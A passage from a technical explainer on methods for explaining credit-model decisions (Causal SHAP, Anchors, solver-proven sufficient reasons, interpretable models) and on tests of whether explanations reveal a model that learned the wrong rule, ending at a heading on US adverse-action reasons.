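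The repaired weights, however, measure something other than the change in the estimate, so they no longer add up to it. For the patient who ate 100 grams, glucose gets about +4 points and breakfast gets 0, although the estimate fell from 15% to 0.3%. A positive weight also doesn't show that glucose causes diabetes, since in the example the disease raises the glucose reading. The method also needs a diagram of what causes what, with no hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. With 20 features, there are 524,288 such sets for each feature.

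*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn the diagram from the data. It first runs the PC algorithm, which links every pair of variables and then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent, given some of the others. Next, it estimates the strength of each remaining causal path and uses these strengths to scale the Shapley values. Finally, it rescales them so that they add up to the prediction again.

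In a simulated example, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, but coffee does not raise the risk. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, more than half of the 3.24 it gave smoking, while Causal SHAP gave coffee zero. The gains from Causal SHAP were tiny on two real medical datasets, where nobody knows the true causal diagram. When the researchers added features in order of importance, predictions for one dataset reached an average score of 0.859 with Causal SHAP and 0.855 with Kernel SHAP, and each score varied by more than 0.02 between runs.

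Causal SHAP assumes that no relevant variable is missing. If the data didn't include smoking, coffee and cancer would remain correlated whatever else the algorithm took into account, so it would keep the link between them and could again treat coffee as a cause. Lenders face this problem constantly, because they don't record most of what makes people default. In the original phone example, the real cause was missing from the data, so Causal SHAP could not have ruled out the phone as a cause.

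Even when Causal SHAP works, it may hide what the model did. Kernel SHAP's score for coffee probably described the model correctly, since the model had coffee as an input and could have used it. Causal SHAP removes that score and divides the credit among the other features. Suppose a lender's records include the applicant's irregular income, but its model relies on her prepaid phone anyway. Causal SHAP could leave out the phone and attribute the refusal to her income, and neither she nor a regulator would learn from the explanation that the lender was refusing people over their phones. The defenders of ordinary attributions have the stronger argument here, because an explanation of a decision should include the bad reasons for it.

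Georgiades and Varnava's Causal Attribution Score (CAS) avoids this confusion because it is not presented as an explanation of a prediction. The user names some actions, each with a starting level and a target level, and the score divides their combined effect on the real outcome among them. In lending, the actions might be paying off a collection account and reducing a card balance, and the outcome would be repayment of the loan.

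The score relies on assumptions that the data can't fully check:

- Each action must be well defined. "Earn more" is not, because a pay rise and a second job could affect repayment differently.
- What happened to people who took the action must be what the action would bring about.
- Among people with the same recorded features, those who took the action must not differ in other relevant ways from those who didn't.
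- Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of taking the action and some chance of not taking it.
- The user must specify whether one person's action can affect another's outcome.

The comparison between similar people is probably the hardest to defend in lending. People who pay off an old phone bill may be more careful with money, and would have repaid their loans more often even without paying the bill. A lender could avoid this problem with a randomised trial, for instance by paying off small debts for some applicants chosen at random.

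In simulations where Georgiades and Varnava knew the true effects of three actions, CAS picked the most important one for 80% of people. Estimating each action's effect separately did so for 78%. CAS also estimated the shares more accurately, but the advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact.

Another comparison of SHAP with a related score used real data about retirement savings. SHAP ranked having an individual retirement account second among the features that predicted people's wealth. The related score ranked it only seventh among the features that explained who gained most from being eligible for a workplace pension plan. The two rankings measure different things, so SHAP was not wrong. But someone deciding whom to offer a pension plan would need the second ranking, and improving the first would not produce it.

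## How rule-based explanations are made and what they guarantee

Under models A and B, the applicant got the same weights: collection account 0.5, low income 0.5. Rules give her different letters. Model A refuses only people with both problems, so one rule describes it:

- If an applicant has a collection account *and* a low income, the model refuses.

Model B refuses people with either problem, which takes two rules:

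- If an applicant has a collection account, the model refuses, whatever her income.
- If an applicant has a low income, the model refuses, with or without a collection account.

The conditions in each rule are sufficient for a refusal. While they hold, no change to the rest of the application reverses the decision.

These rules were easy to write because two yes-or-no features have only four combinations, whereas twenty have about a million. For a larger model, a lender can test candidate rules on a sample of altered applications, prove them from the model's structure, or instead use a model that consists of rules.

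### Anchors: rules tested on samples

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, took the first approach. An anchor is a set of conditions that the applicant meets and that nearly always leads to the decision she got. Two numbers describe it, where f is the model, x the applicant and z an altered application:

precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z meets the conditions

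coverage = the probability that z meets the conditions

The method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. It estimates precision from a sample, so it accepts a rule only when there is 95% confidence that the rule's true precision meets that threshold.

To make an altered application, the program takes a past applicant's whole record and overwrites only the features in the rule. The other features still fit together, which is an improvement on LIME, where each feature is drawn separately. An overwritten feature can still conflict with the rest, for example when the program applies a rule about 22-year-olds by changing the age to 22 in the record of someone with thirty years in the same job.

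Suppose 25% of past applicants have a low income, 10% have a collection account, and the two are unrelated. The candidate rules then have these values:

| Conditions | Precision, model A | Precision, model B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Collection account | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Low income | 10% | 100% | 25% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |

Under model A, only the rule with both conditions passes. Under model B, three rules pass, and the method returns "low income", which has the most coverage. That rule is true, but the applicant would not learn from it that the phone bill is also enough to get her application rejected.

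The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. To save model runs, it treats the choice of which candidate to test next as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, it tests one altered application for the candidate with the best results so far and one for the competing candidate that could still turn out to be better. It stops when the competing candidate can't plausibly be more than 10 percentage points ahead. The search keeps the ten best candidates at each stage, so one bad choice early on does not ruin the result.

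Checking a rule takes longer when its true precision is close to the threshold. An ordinary statistical test needs roughly 200 altered applications to confirm that a rule with a true precision of 97% beats the 95% threshold, and about 4,700 for a rule at 95.5%. Ribeiro and colleagues needed a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation.

One test of the method used loans from LendingClub and a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted late payment or default. One anchor for a "bad loan" prediction was a FICO score of 649 or less. An anchor for a "good loan" prediction was a FICO score between 649 and 699 combined with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

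They also compared Anchors with LIME by simulating a reader who sees the explanation of one case and uses it to predict the model's output for others. The anchor reader makes a prediction only when the rule applies. A naive LIME reader applies the weights to every case, which makes mistakes more likely. The researchers therefore added a cautious LIME reader, who predicts only when the surrogate gives a clear answer, and they tuned the cut-off on the test data until this reader was as precise as the anchor reader. These are the results for LendingClub:

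| Model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, cautious LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors look very good here, but across three datasets and three models, cautious LIME covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine combinations. Still, no real reader could tune the cut-off as the researchers did, whereas anyone can see whether a rule applies. A later section discusses the study Ribeiro and colleagues ran with people.

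### Rules that a solver proves

A rule that meets Anchors' 95% precision threshold can still have exceptions, and an applicant may need to know about one of them. Suppose a model refuses people who have a collection account and no savings account with the lender, and 96% of past applicants have no such savings account. The rule "refuse anyone with a collection account" then has a precision of 96%, so Anchors would accept it. But the applicant could get the loan by opening a savings account, which the rule doesn't mention.

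A formal sufficient reason allows no exceptions. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, define it, under the name "abductive explanation", as a set S of the applicant's feature values that meets two conditions:

- Every possible input that shares the values in S gets the same decision, whatever its other values.
- Dropping any one value from S would break this guarantee.

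Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes anchors as heuristic approximations of prime implicants.

To find one, a program writes the model as a list of logical statements and passes them to a solver, software that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. Chagas and colleagues illustrate the statements with a small tree:

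| Age | Income | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or over | $50,000 or more | −1 |
| 30 or over | Under $50,000 | +1 |
| 25 to 29 | Any | +3 |
| Under 25 | Any | −2 |

Suppose this tree is the whole model and the lender refuses anyone with an output of zero or more. A 40-year-old who earns $40,000 gets +1 and is refused. The program first tests whether it can drop her income from the explanation. It uses the solver to check whether "age is 40" and "the output is below zero" can both be true alongside the statements in the table. They can if her income is $60,000, which is a counterexample, so income stays. The program then restores her income and drops her age. An age of 20 gives −2, so age stays too, and the reason contains both features.

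For a 27-year-old, however, the solver reports in the first check that the statements contradict one another, because no level of income makes the output negative at that age. This proves that income is irrelevant to the refusal. The solver handles whole ranges of income at once, so it doesn't have to try every figure. The check works the same way for a boosted-tree model, except that the solver has to add up the outputs of many trees.

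The program needs to check each feature only once, because if a set of conditions fails to guarantee the decision, every smaller set of those conditions fails too. But it has to drop features one at a time, testing each against those that remain. Under model B, it can drop either the collection account or low income, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason a program cannot test features separately and then discard all those that pass.

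The proof covers every input the model could receive, including applicants who could not exist. This is less harmful than LIME's impossible perturbations because the reason still holds for all real applicants, though it may include a condition that is needed only because of impossible ones. A lender can avoid such conditions by giving the solver facts about the world. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above $50,000.

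In its basic form, the reason also lists exact values, such as "age 40 and income $40,000", which few other people share. Researchers have extended the definition to allow ranges, so the program can report "age 30 or over and income under $50,000" instead.

### Which models the solvers can handle

Rule-based explanations are easiest to make for decision trees. By 2022, researchers had also found workable encodings for random forests and boosted trees, which often perform best on tabular data. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports that a solver-based method for random forests outperformed Anchors.

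Chagas and colleagues explained 200 predictions by boosted-tree models on each of four datasets, 100 for each outcome. This table gives the average number of features in a reason:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Reasons for one outcome | Reasons for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Census income | 14 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Spam email | 57 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

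Most people could follow the mushroom rules, but a reason with 13 conditions is harder because it exceeds the suggested limit of about seven that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

The guarantee also covers only the model's decision, not its confidence. For one of the two outcomes in the census data, the model's average confidence was 87%, but the reasons guaranteed a confidence of only 58%. In lending, a single proven reason could cover an applicant whom the model puts at 79% and another at 10%, since the lender refuses both. Chagas and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum confidence for the guarantee. In the census data, raising it to 79% added less than one feature to each reason on average.

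Neural networks are much harder. Checking whether a single set of features is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a proof on a toy network with three inputs. They fix the second and third inputs at their original values, let the first take any value from 0 to 1, and carry the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. The score for the first class ends up between 15 and 22, and the second between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the second class always wins and the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

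These ranges take a long time to calculate exactly in larger networks. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike to make a smaller network with known error bounds. Any reason proven for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the reason is too long, they enlarge the smaller network step by step. They also tested heuristic explanations and found that most were not sufficient. The test is strict, because an explanation fails if there is even one exception anywhere in the permitted range.

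FAME finds explanations faster by calculating a limit on the combined effect of many features, so it can discard them together. On four networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues found minimal reasons in 9 to 138 seconds on average. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

But the reasons contained between 114 and 333 features on average. The proofs also covered only changes to the remaining pixels of at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A similar proof for a loan might show that the refusal stands if her income stays the same and nothing else changes by more than a few percent, which is a far weaker guarantee than one that holds whatever else the application contains.

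Credit models usually have dozens of inputs rather than thousands, and many lenders use tree-based models. For credit models, the length of an explanation is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. However, the solver needs access to the model itself, so an outside auditor who can only submit applications would have to use sampling.

### Models that are rules or scorecards from the start

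A lender can avoid the gap between explanation and model by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records.

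Ribeiro and colleagues are less optimistic. In their view, readable models are often not accurate enough, and almost none suit text or images.

Siala and colleagues provide some evidence on loans. They retrained the types of model from the Anchors experiments and added random forests. Logistic regression is the closest of these to a scorecard, because it adds up a fixed contribution from each feature and a lender can print it as a table of points. The next table shows each model's accuracy on test data.

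| Model | LendingClub loans | Census income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.5% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| Random forest | 83.6% | 85.6% | 75.5% |
| Boosted trees | 82.9% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Neural network | 82.5% | 83.6% | 71.5% |

The readable model was as accurate as the others on the loan data, but 15 percentage points less accurate than the best model on the reoffending data. Rudin's claim therefore holds for this credit dataset, but a lender would have to check it on its own data. The LendingClub predictions may be unusually easy to simplify, since the anchors suggest that the FICO score alone determines many of them. Accuracy is also a crude metric for lending, because it doesn't measure how well a model ranks applicants on the same side of the cut-off.

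Even a readable model can produce misleading explanations. Suppose a lender writes model B as a decision tree that first refuses everyone with a collection account, then refuses anyone else with a low income. A woman with a low income and no collection account follows the path "if no collection account and low income, then refuse". The first condition is redundant, since the model refuses everyone with a low income, but a reader might think that her clean record counted against her.

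Siala and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in 175 classification trees built with scikit-learn, a standard software package. On average, a third of the conditions in those trees were unnecessary. Trees built by an optimal method had fewer.

In a set of separate rules, two rules with opposite outcomes can apply to the same person. In rule sets learned with the Orange package, about half of all pairs of rules with different outcomes could conflict in this way. When two rules conflict, the software needs a tie-break, and a rule that matches an applicant no longer guarantees her result. If a rule set has no such conflicts and no redundant conditions, a loan officer can read a formal sufficient reason directly from the matching rule. Otherwise, explaining a rule-based model may require a solver.

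### Trees fitted to LIME's samples

Some methods keep LIME's sampling and replace only its linear surrogate. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a regression tree, whose branches a reader can follow as rules. It illustrates why this might help with the example of a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches of the image weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77%, and revealing the second raised it to just 81%. A tree can express that the patches largely duplicate each other, which a sum of separate weights can't, and it would also distinguish model A from model B.

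Sokol and Flach prove that their tree can match the model perfectly under certain conditions. A perfect match is possible with image patches because each pattern of visible and hidden patches produces exactly one altered image, and a large enough tree can give every pattern its own branch. In LIME's default features for tables, a 0 for income stands for many different incomes, to which the model may respond differently, so no tree built on those features is guaranteed to match the model perfectly.

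Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared linear surrogates, plain trees and their own neural decision trees on eight datasets, none of them about credit. In each case the model being explained was a neural network. A plain tree fitted better than a linear surrogate on six datasets and worse on two. Four of the results show the range, with fidelity measured as R²:

| Dataset | Linear | Plain tree | Neural tree |
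|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Where the linear surrogate fits well, the model is probably close to linear, and a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps.

Over repeated runs, plain trees scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for stability on every dataset, about the same as linear surrogates. The neural trees scored only 0.82 on one dataset. However, these scores measure how consistent the feature importances are, not the rules. Two trees that split income at $25,000 and at $31,000 could have identical importances but give the applicant different income targets.

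A tree surrogate has all the faults that sampling causes in LIME. It still learns from unlikely applicants, and its rules still depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. It can also magnify sampling error, because a few different perturbations may change the first split and therefore every branch below it. Most importantly, the rule describes the tree, so it may be false of the lender's model if the tree fits that model poorly. Running a logic solver on the tree would also prove something only about the tree.

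### Unstable, long and conflicting rules

Anchors also depend on a random sample. The default tolerance lets the search accept a candidate whose precision is up to 10 points below that of the best one, so two runs may build different rules. Ribeiro and colleagues left the study of such settings for later work, and their comparison with LIME did not test whether a second run would return the same anchor. A solver has no sampling error, but it can return different reasons if the user changes the order in which it tests the features.

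Like LIME, anchors divide continuous features into bins, which the Alan Turing Institute notes can create arbitrary thresholds. For example, an applicant who earns $27,900 might get a rule about "income of $28,000 or less" even though nothing in the model changes at $28,000.

Rules tend to be longest for people near the decision boundary, since almost any change could reverse the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues show a census record that the model placed in the higher income group with a probability of only 57%. Its anchor used nine of the record's 12 features. They suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases. Long rules are a drawback in lending because the applicants who narrowly miss the threshold have the most use for an explanation.

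Ribeiro and colleagues expected conflicts between anchors to be unlikely. Siala and colleagues checked this by generating anchors for every case in the validation data and using a solver to find pairs that predict different outcomes but could apply to the same person. They found conflicts for all 12 combinations of dataset and model. For boosted trees on the LendingClub data, 260 anchors produced 384 conflicting pairs, or 2.5% of the pairs with different outcomes. For logistic regression, 9.4% of such pairs conflicted. The longest LendingClub anchors had 14 to 16 conditions, depending on the model.

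Anchors can conflict even when each one meets the program's guarantee. The rules "refuse if income is under $25,000" and "approve if the applicant has spent ten years in the same job" can each be right 95% of the time, but one of them must be wrong about a person who meets both conditions. The solver also included hypothetical people in its count, so the share of real applicants who meet conflicting anchors may be lower.

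### Several true reasons, and what to change

Proven reasons can't conflict, but there can be many of them. Suppose a scorecard deducts 30 points for a collection account, 25 for a low income and 10 for a short credit history, and the lender refuses anyone who loses 40 points or more. An applicant with all three problems loses 65. Two sets of conditions are sufficient and contain nothing unnecessary:

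- Collection account and low income (55 points)
- Collection account and short credit history (40 points)

Both explanations are correct. A solver returns the first if it tries to drop credit history before income, and the second if it tries to drop income first. A lender could choose the order that produces the more convenient letter, much as it could choose a random seed for LIME.

Listing every reason would prevent this, but the list can be very long. If a model refused anyone with at least ten of 20 warning signs, an applicant with all 20 would have 184,756 minimal reasons. The table of points is much shorter, and together with the cut-off it is enough to answer every question about the decision. Weights are therefore the better explanation for a model that actually adds up points.

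Neither reason directly shows the applicant what to change. The model refuses her as long as all the conditions in any one sufficient reason hold, so to get the loan she has to make at least one condition in every sufficient reason false. Paying off the collection account and having it removed does this for both reasons and reduces her loss to 35 points, so she gets the loan. Raising her income affects only the first reason and leaves her loss at 40 points, so the model still refuses her. If the lender had sent her only the first reason, she might well have chosen to raise her income.

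This is also why fixing one problem was enough under model A, which has a single reason, but not under model B, which has two. A solver can search directly for a contrastive explanation, the smallest set of features whose change could reverse the decision. The lender would still have to check which changes are realistic.

An anchor gives her even less guidance, because it covers only cases that meet its conditions. In the sample letter at the start, the model refused 97 in 100 applications like hers with a collection account less than two years old and an income under $25,000. Her account is fourteen months old, so the rule will stop applying to her in ten months, but it doesn't show whether the model will approve the loan then.

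## Whether attributions reveal a model that applies the wrong rule

A lender's policy might be to ignore collection accounts once they are two years old, while its model has learned to refuse every applicant who has one. Someone checking the model would want the explanations to reveal this mistake. Testing whether they do is hard with real loans, because nobody can write down the correct rule for who will repay. Researchers can instead invent a benefit and choose the eligibility rule themselves.

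In 2021, Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, used a fictional payment for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Trevor Bench-Capon had devised it in 1993 to find out whether neural networks could learn legal rules from cases. A person qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

- She has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- She has paid at least four of her last five contributions.
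- She is the patient's spouse.
- She is not absent from the UK.
- She has less than £3,000 in capital.
- She lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if her spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if her spouse is an out-patient.

The last condition makes little sense as policy, but Bench-Capon wanted a range of difficulty and expected this one to be the hardest to learn. Together the conditions use 12 features. Each case also contained 52 meaningless numbers, so the networks had to learn which features mattered.

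### How a network can be right without the rule

A network trained on 50,000 cases classified 99.8% of new, similar cases correctly, although it had not properly learned the age-gender condition or the patient-distance condition.

It could do this because ineligible people usually failed several conditions. Half of the cases were eligible. For each ineligible case, the researchers chose one condition for the person to fail and filled in the remaining features at random, so the person probably failed some of the other conditions too. In the original 1993 data, ineligible people failed 4.1 conditions on average, and four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

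With the 2021 recipe for generating cases, ignoring conditions lowers accuracy even less. A network that completely ignores the age-gender and patient-distance conditions makes a mistake only when an ineligible person meets the other four. For someone chosen to fail one of the two ignored conditions, the probability of meeting the other four is 6/32 (contributions) × 1/2 (spouse) × 1/2 (absence) × 3/10 (capital), or about 1.4%. Only a third of ineligible people were chosen to fail one of the ignored conditions, and half of all cases are ineligible, so the network would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. Its accuracy would be 99.8%, the same as the real network's.

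Real benefit rules overlap similarly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) turned several sets of US rules into programs and listed every possible combination of facts. At least two independent reasons applied in 70% of the refusals for food assistance and 96% of those for public housing. These figures count each combination once, so the shares among actual applicants may differ.

Steging and colleagues built test sets that test one condition at a time. In the age-gender set, all 40,000 people meet the other five conditions, and only age and gender decide whether they qualify. The patient-distance set works the same way. The researchers also trained networks on "single-failure" data, in which each ineligible person fails exactly one condition. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer. Networks with two or three layers did about as well.

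| Training data | Ordinary cases | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network scored 60.2% on the age-gender test and 64.4% on the patient-distance test. These are poor results, because refusing everyone would score 57.5% and 50%. The network must have recognised almost every eligible person to reach 99.8% on ordinary cases, so nearly all its errors on these two tests must be wrong approvals. It therefore approved roughly 70% of the people who failed only the condition being tested.

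The networks were large enough to learn the two conditions. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only these two conditions and no meaningless features, and networks of the same kind scored about 98% or more on both tests. With the ordinary data, the conditions hardly affected accuracy, so training did little to make the networks learn them.

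### What SHAP and LIME showed

The researchers then explained 500 ordinary test cases with SHAP and averaged the results. For the network trained on 2,400 cases, gender and patient type were not among the top 20 features, and distance mattered no more than the meaningless numbers. Anyone who knew the rule could see from these averages that the network had not learned all of it.

With 50,000 cases, the explanations no longer showed the fault. Patient type and distance now had high weights, and the meaningless features had low ones. Gender still had a low weight, as it should, since it matters only between the ages of 60 and 64. Steging and colleagues concluded that the SHAP and LIME explanations alone could not have revealed that this network had learned the wrong rule.

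There is less evidence about LIME. It has no built-in way to combine explanations of many cases, so all the averages came from SHAP. The researchers looked at 120 LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network and training data, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results.

In one case they describe, an 84-year-old woman lives 74 miles from the hospital where her spouse is an out-patient. She qualifies, and the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases approved her. Both LIME and SHAP gave little weight to her gender, the patient type and the distance. The low weight for gender is correct, because an 84-year-old of either gender would qualify. The other two low weights may be a sign that the network applies the wrong rule, but a reader would have to know the correct rule and work through her case to tell which low weights are correct.

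### Important features in the wrong combination

The patient-distance condition resembles "exclusive or", a logical function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Neither patient type nor distance alone gives any information about eligibility. The table compares the correct condition with its exact opposite.

| Patient | Distance from hospital | Correct condition | Reversed condition |
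|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | Under 50 miles | Approve | Refuse |
| In-patient | 50 miles or more | Refuse | Approve |
| Out-patient | Under 50 miles | Refuse | Approve |
| Out-patient | 50 miles or more | Approve | Refuse |

Suppose a person meets the other five conditions and all four combinations of the two features are equally common. Before SHAP adds either feature, the average output is 0.5. Adding the first feature leaves it at 0.5, and adding the second moves it to 1 (approval) or 0 (refusal). Averaged over both orders, each feature gets a weight of 0.25 for an approval or −0.25 for a refusal, under both versions of the condition. A chart that averages the size of the weights would therefore look the same for a network that gets all of these cases right and one that gets them all wrong.

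LIME has a different problem with this condition. With a wide kernel, approvals are equally common among perturbations that keep the patient type and those that change it, so LIME gives patient type a weight of about zero. Distance also gets a weight of about zero, so a network that applies the condition perfectly appears to ignore it. With 64 features, LIME's default kernel is wide enough to cause this.

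Weights can hide a wrong threshold, as with the two income cut-offs earlier. After Bench-Capon retrained the 1993 networks on single-failure cases, the networks approved women from about age 45 and men from about age 50.

Learned rules can also be wrong, but the mistake is easier to see. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned rules from the same benefit data. The rules were reportedly very accurate but included no condition on contributions. Anyone who compared them with the six conditions would notice the omission.

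### When a weight contradicts an accepted rule

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a weight shows much less about a fault in the model than a user might reasonably think, even when it contradicts something everyone accepts. For example, a refused loan applicant might think she has grounds to contest the decision if LIME shows that a higher income would lower her estimate, since everyone accepts that earning more should not hurt an applicant.

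They compare the lender's estimate with the true probability that people with the applicant's features repay. A decision is correct, given those features, if the lender would make the same decision using the true probability. This allows four claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The model is inaccurate somewhere | The estimate is wrong for at least one possible applicant close to her |
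| A decision is wrong somewhere | The lender makes the wrong decision for at least one possible applicant close to her |
| Her decision is wrong, given her features | The true probability for people like her is on the other side of the threshold |
| Her decision is wrong about her | The lender refused her, but she would have repaid |

Only the last two are reasons to reverse the refusal. Most models are inaccurate somewhere.

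The theorem assumes that the accepted rule is correct near the applicant, meaning that of two people who differ only in income, the one who earns more is at least as likely to repay. Under this assumption, if LIME gives income a negative weight and the surrogate fits the model closely enough, the model must be inaccurate somewhere near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the assumption can fail, for example if exceptionally high incomes come from volatile self-employment.

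The proof is by contradiction. If the model were accurate everywhere near her, its estimate would never fall as income rose, but the surrogate's line falls. The never-falling function closest to a falling line is a flat one, so the average squared disagreement between the model and the surrogate would be at least the variance of the line. If the measured disagreement is smaller than that, the model must be inaccurate somewhere near her. For example, if the line falls by 2 points per $1,000 and the perturbations are spread evenly from $22,000 to $26,000, the typical (root-mean-square) disagreement has to be below 2.3 points for the proof to apply.

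The theorem also requires LIME to draw each feature independently and to keep every perturbation close to the applicant. LIME's default settings don't meet the second requirement, so a conflict in an ordinary LIME explanation may come from the model's outputs for people quite unlike her.

Even when every requirement is met, the model's decision about a person may be correct. In the paper's counterexample, a single feature ranges from 0 to 1, the true probability equals the feature's value, and the approval threshold is 50%. Near a person at 0.6, the model's estimate falls from 100% at 0.5 to 60% at 0.7, while the true probability rises from 50% to 70%. LIME matches the model perfectly, so it gives the feature a negative weight when the weight should be positive. The model's estimates are wrong for almost everyone in this range, but it correctly approves them all.

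The same thing can happen with a refusal. Here the lender's threshold is 80%, and the last two columns show two possible truths about the same model:

| Income | Model's estimate | True probability, first possibility | True probability, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| $24,000 | 71% | 65% | 84% |
| $26,000 | 67% | 70% | 86% |

Our applicant earns $24,000, so the refusal is correct under the first possibility and wrong under the second. LIME gives income the same negative weight in both cases because the weight depends only on the model.

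Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in the German Credit data. Their decision tree, trained with no depth limit, refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, and the tree would indeed have approved a loan of 1,382. If a larger loan should never be easier to get, one of those two decisions must be wrong, but the lender could fix the inconsistency by refusing both. The tree was also a deliberately poor model, with 68% accuracy on a dataset where 70% of the applicants are good risks.

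Anchors can support a slightly stronger claim. If an anchor shows that the model refuses people whom a correct rule would approve, and enough possible applicants near her meet the conditions of both the anchor and the rule, then at least one decision near her is wrong, though not necessarily hers.

She could find better evidence about her own decision outside these explanations. She could prove that the lender had a fact wrong and that the corrected application would pass, or submit information that the model never considered. The lender could also train many equally good models. If 30% of them would approve her and 70% would refuse, a model trained this way has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly, because 30% of the models are wrong if she should be refused and 70% are wrong if she should be approved.

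### Test cases built from the rule

Dedicated test cases can show whether a model applies a condition. Steging and colleagues compare them to unit tests, which programmers write to check one part of a program. The researchers first confirm that the model is accurate on ordinary cases. An expert then chooses a condition and builds cases in which that condition alone decides the outcome. Finally, the researchers compare the model's answers with the correct ones. This method works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Plotting the answers by age or distance also shows where the model's threshold lies, which feature weights don't show.

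The tests can also find faults in models of real law. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 cases generated from the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. The networks classified about 97% of all 1,024 possible cases correctly. One condition for having to pay is that the act is imputable to the person, for instance because they were at fault. In a test of this condition, the networks scored 91% to 94%, but always answering "must pay" would have scored 87.5%. The network the researchers examined more closely wrongly predicted a duty to pay in most cases where the act was not imputable.

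In 2023, the same researchers, Steging, Renooij and Verheij, returned to the method in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*. They generated cases about the European right to a fair trial, each described by 32 yes-or-no facts grouped into five issues. They scored networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A network trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.5 on ordinary cases but only 93.1 and 94.9 on tests of the two most complex issues. SHAP showed that the network used all 32 facts, including those behind these two issues. Retraining on single-failure cases raised the two scores to 98.3 and 99.1. The improvement was largest when there were few training cases, and it generally disappeared once the researchers corrupted more than about 40% of the facts.

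This follow-up supports the main finding, but it is not an independent replication. It again used small networks and artificial cases, and it did not repeat the comparison with LIME.

Researchers can also test an explanation against a rule written as a program. Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals, most of which had several independent reasons. Even among explanations that named one true reason in full, 37% cited facts that would not be enough, if changed on their own, to get the person approved.

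All of this requires a rule precise enough to give the right answer for every test case, and an expert who knows which conditions to test. Steging and colleagues offer no general method for building the test sets, and the model can still be wrong about a condition that nobody thinks to test. Test cases can also be as unrealistic as LIME's perturbations. The age-gender set includes five-year-olds who have a spouse and have paid four years of contributions. Mistakes on such cases lower a model's score but would never affect a real claim.

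A lender has such rules for only part of its decision. If its terms require an applicant's income to cover her expenses and the new instalments, the lender can generate applications that fail only this condition and check that the system refuses them. It has no comparable rule for how much a fourteen-month-old phone bill should lower an applicant's estimated chance of repayment. It can still test the principle that more income should not lower this estimate, by raising only the income on thousands of applications and counting how often the estimate falls.

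## From attributions to the reasons US lenders must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses the applicant to give her the principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she has a right to them. The lender does not have to send her feature weights. Turning weights into reasons takes several steps, and each involves a choice that can change the reasons she is given.

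### What the letter must contain

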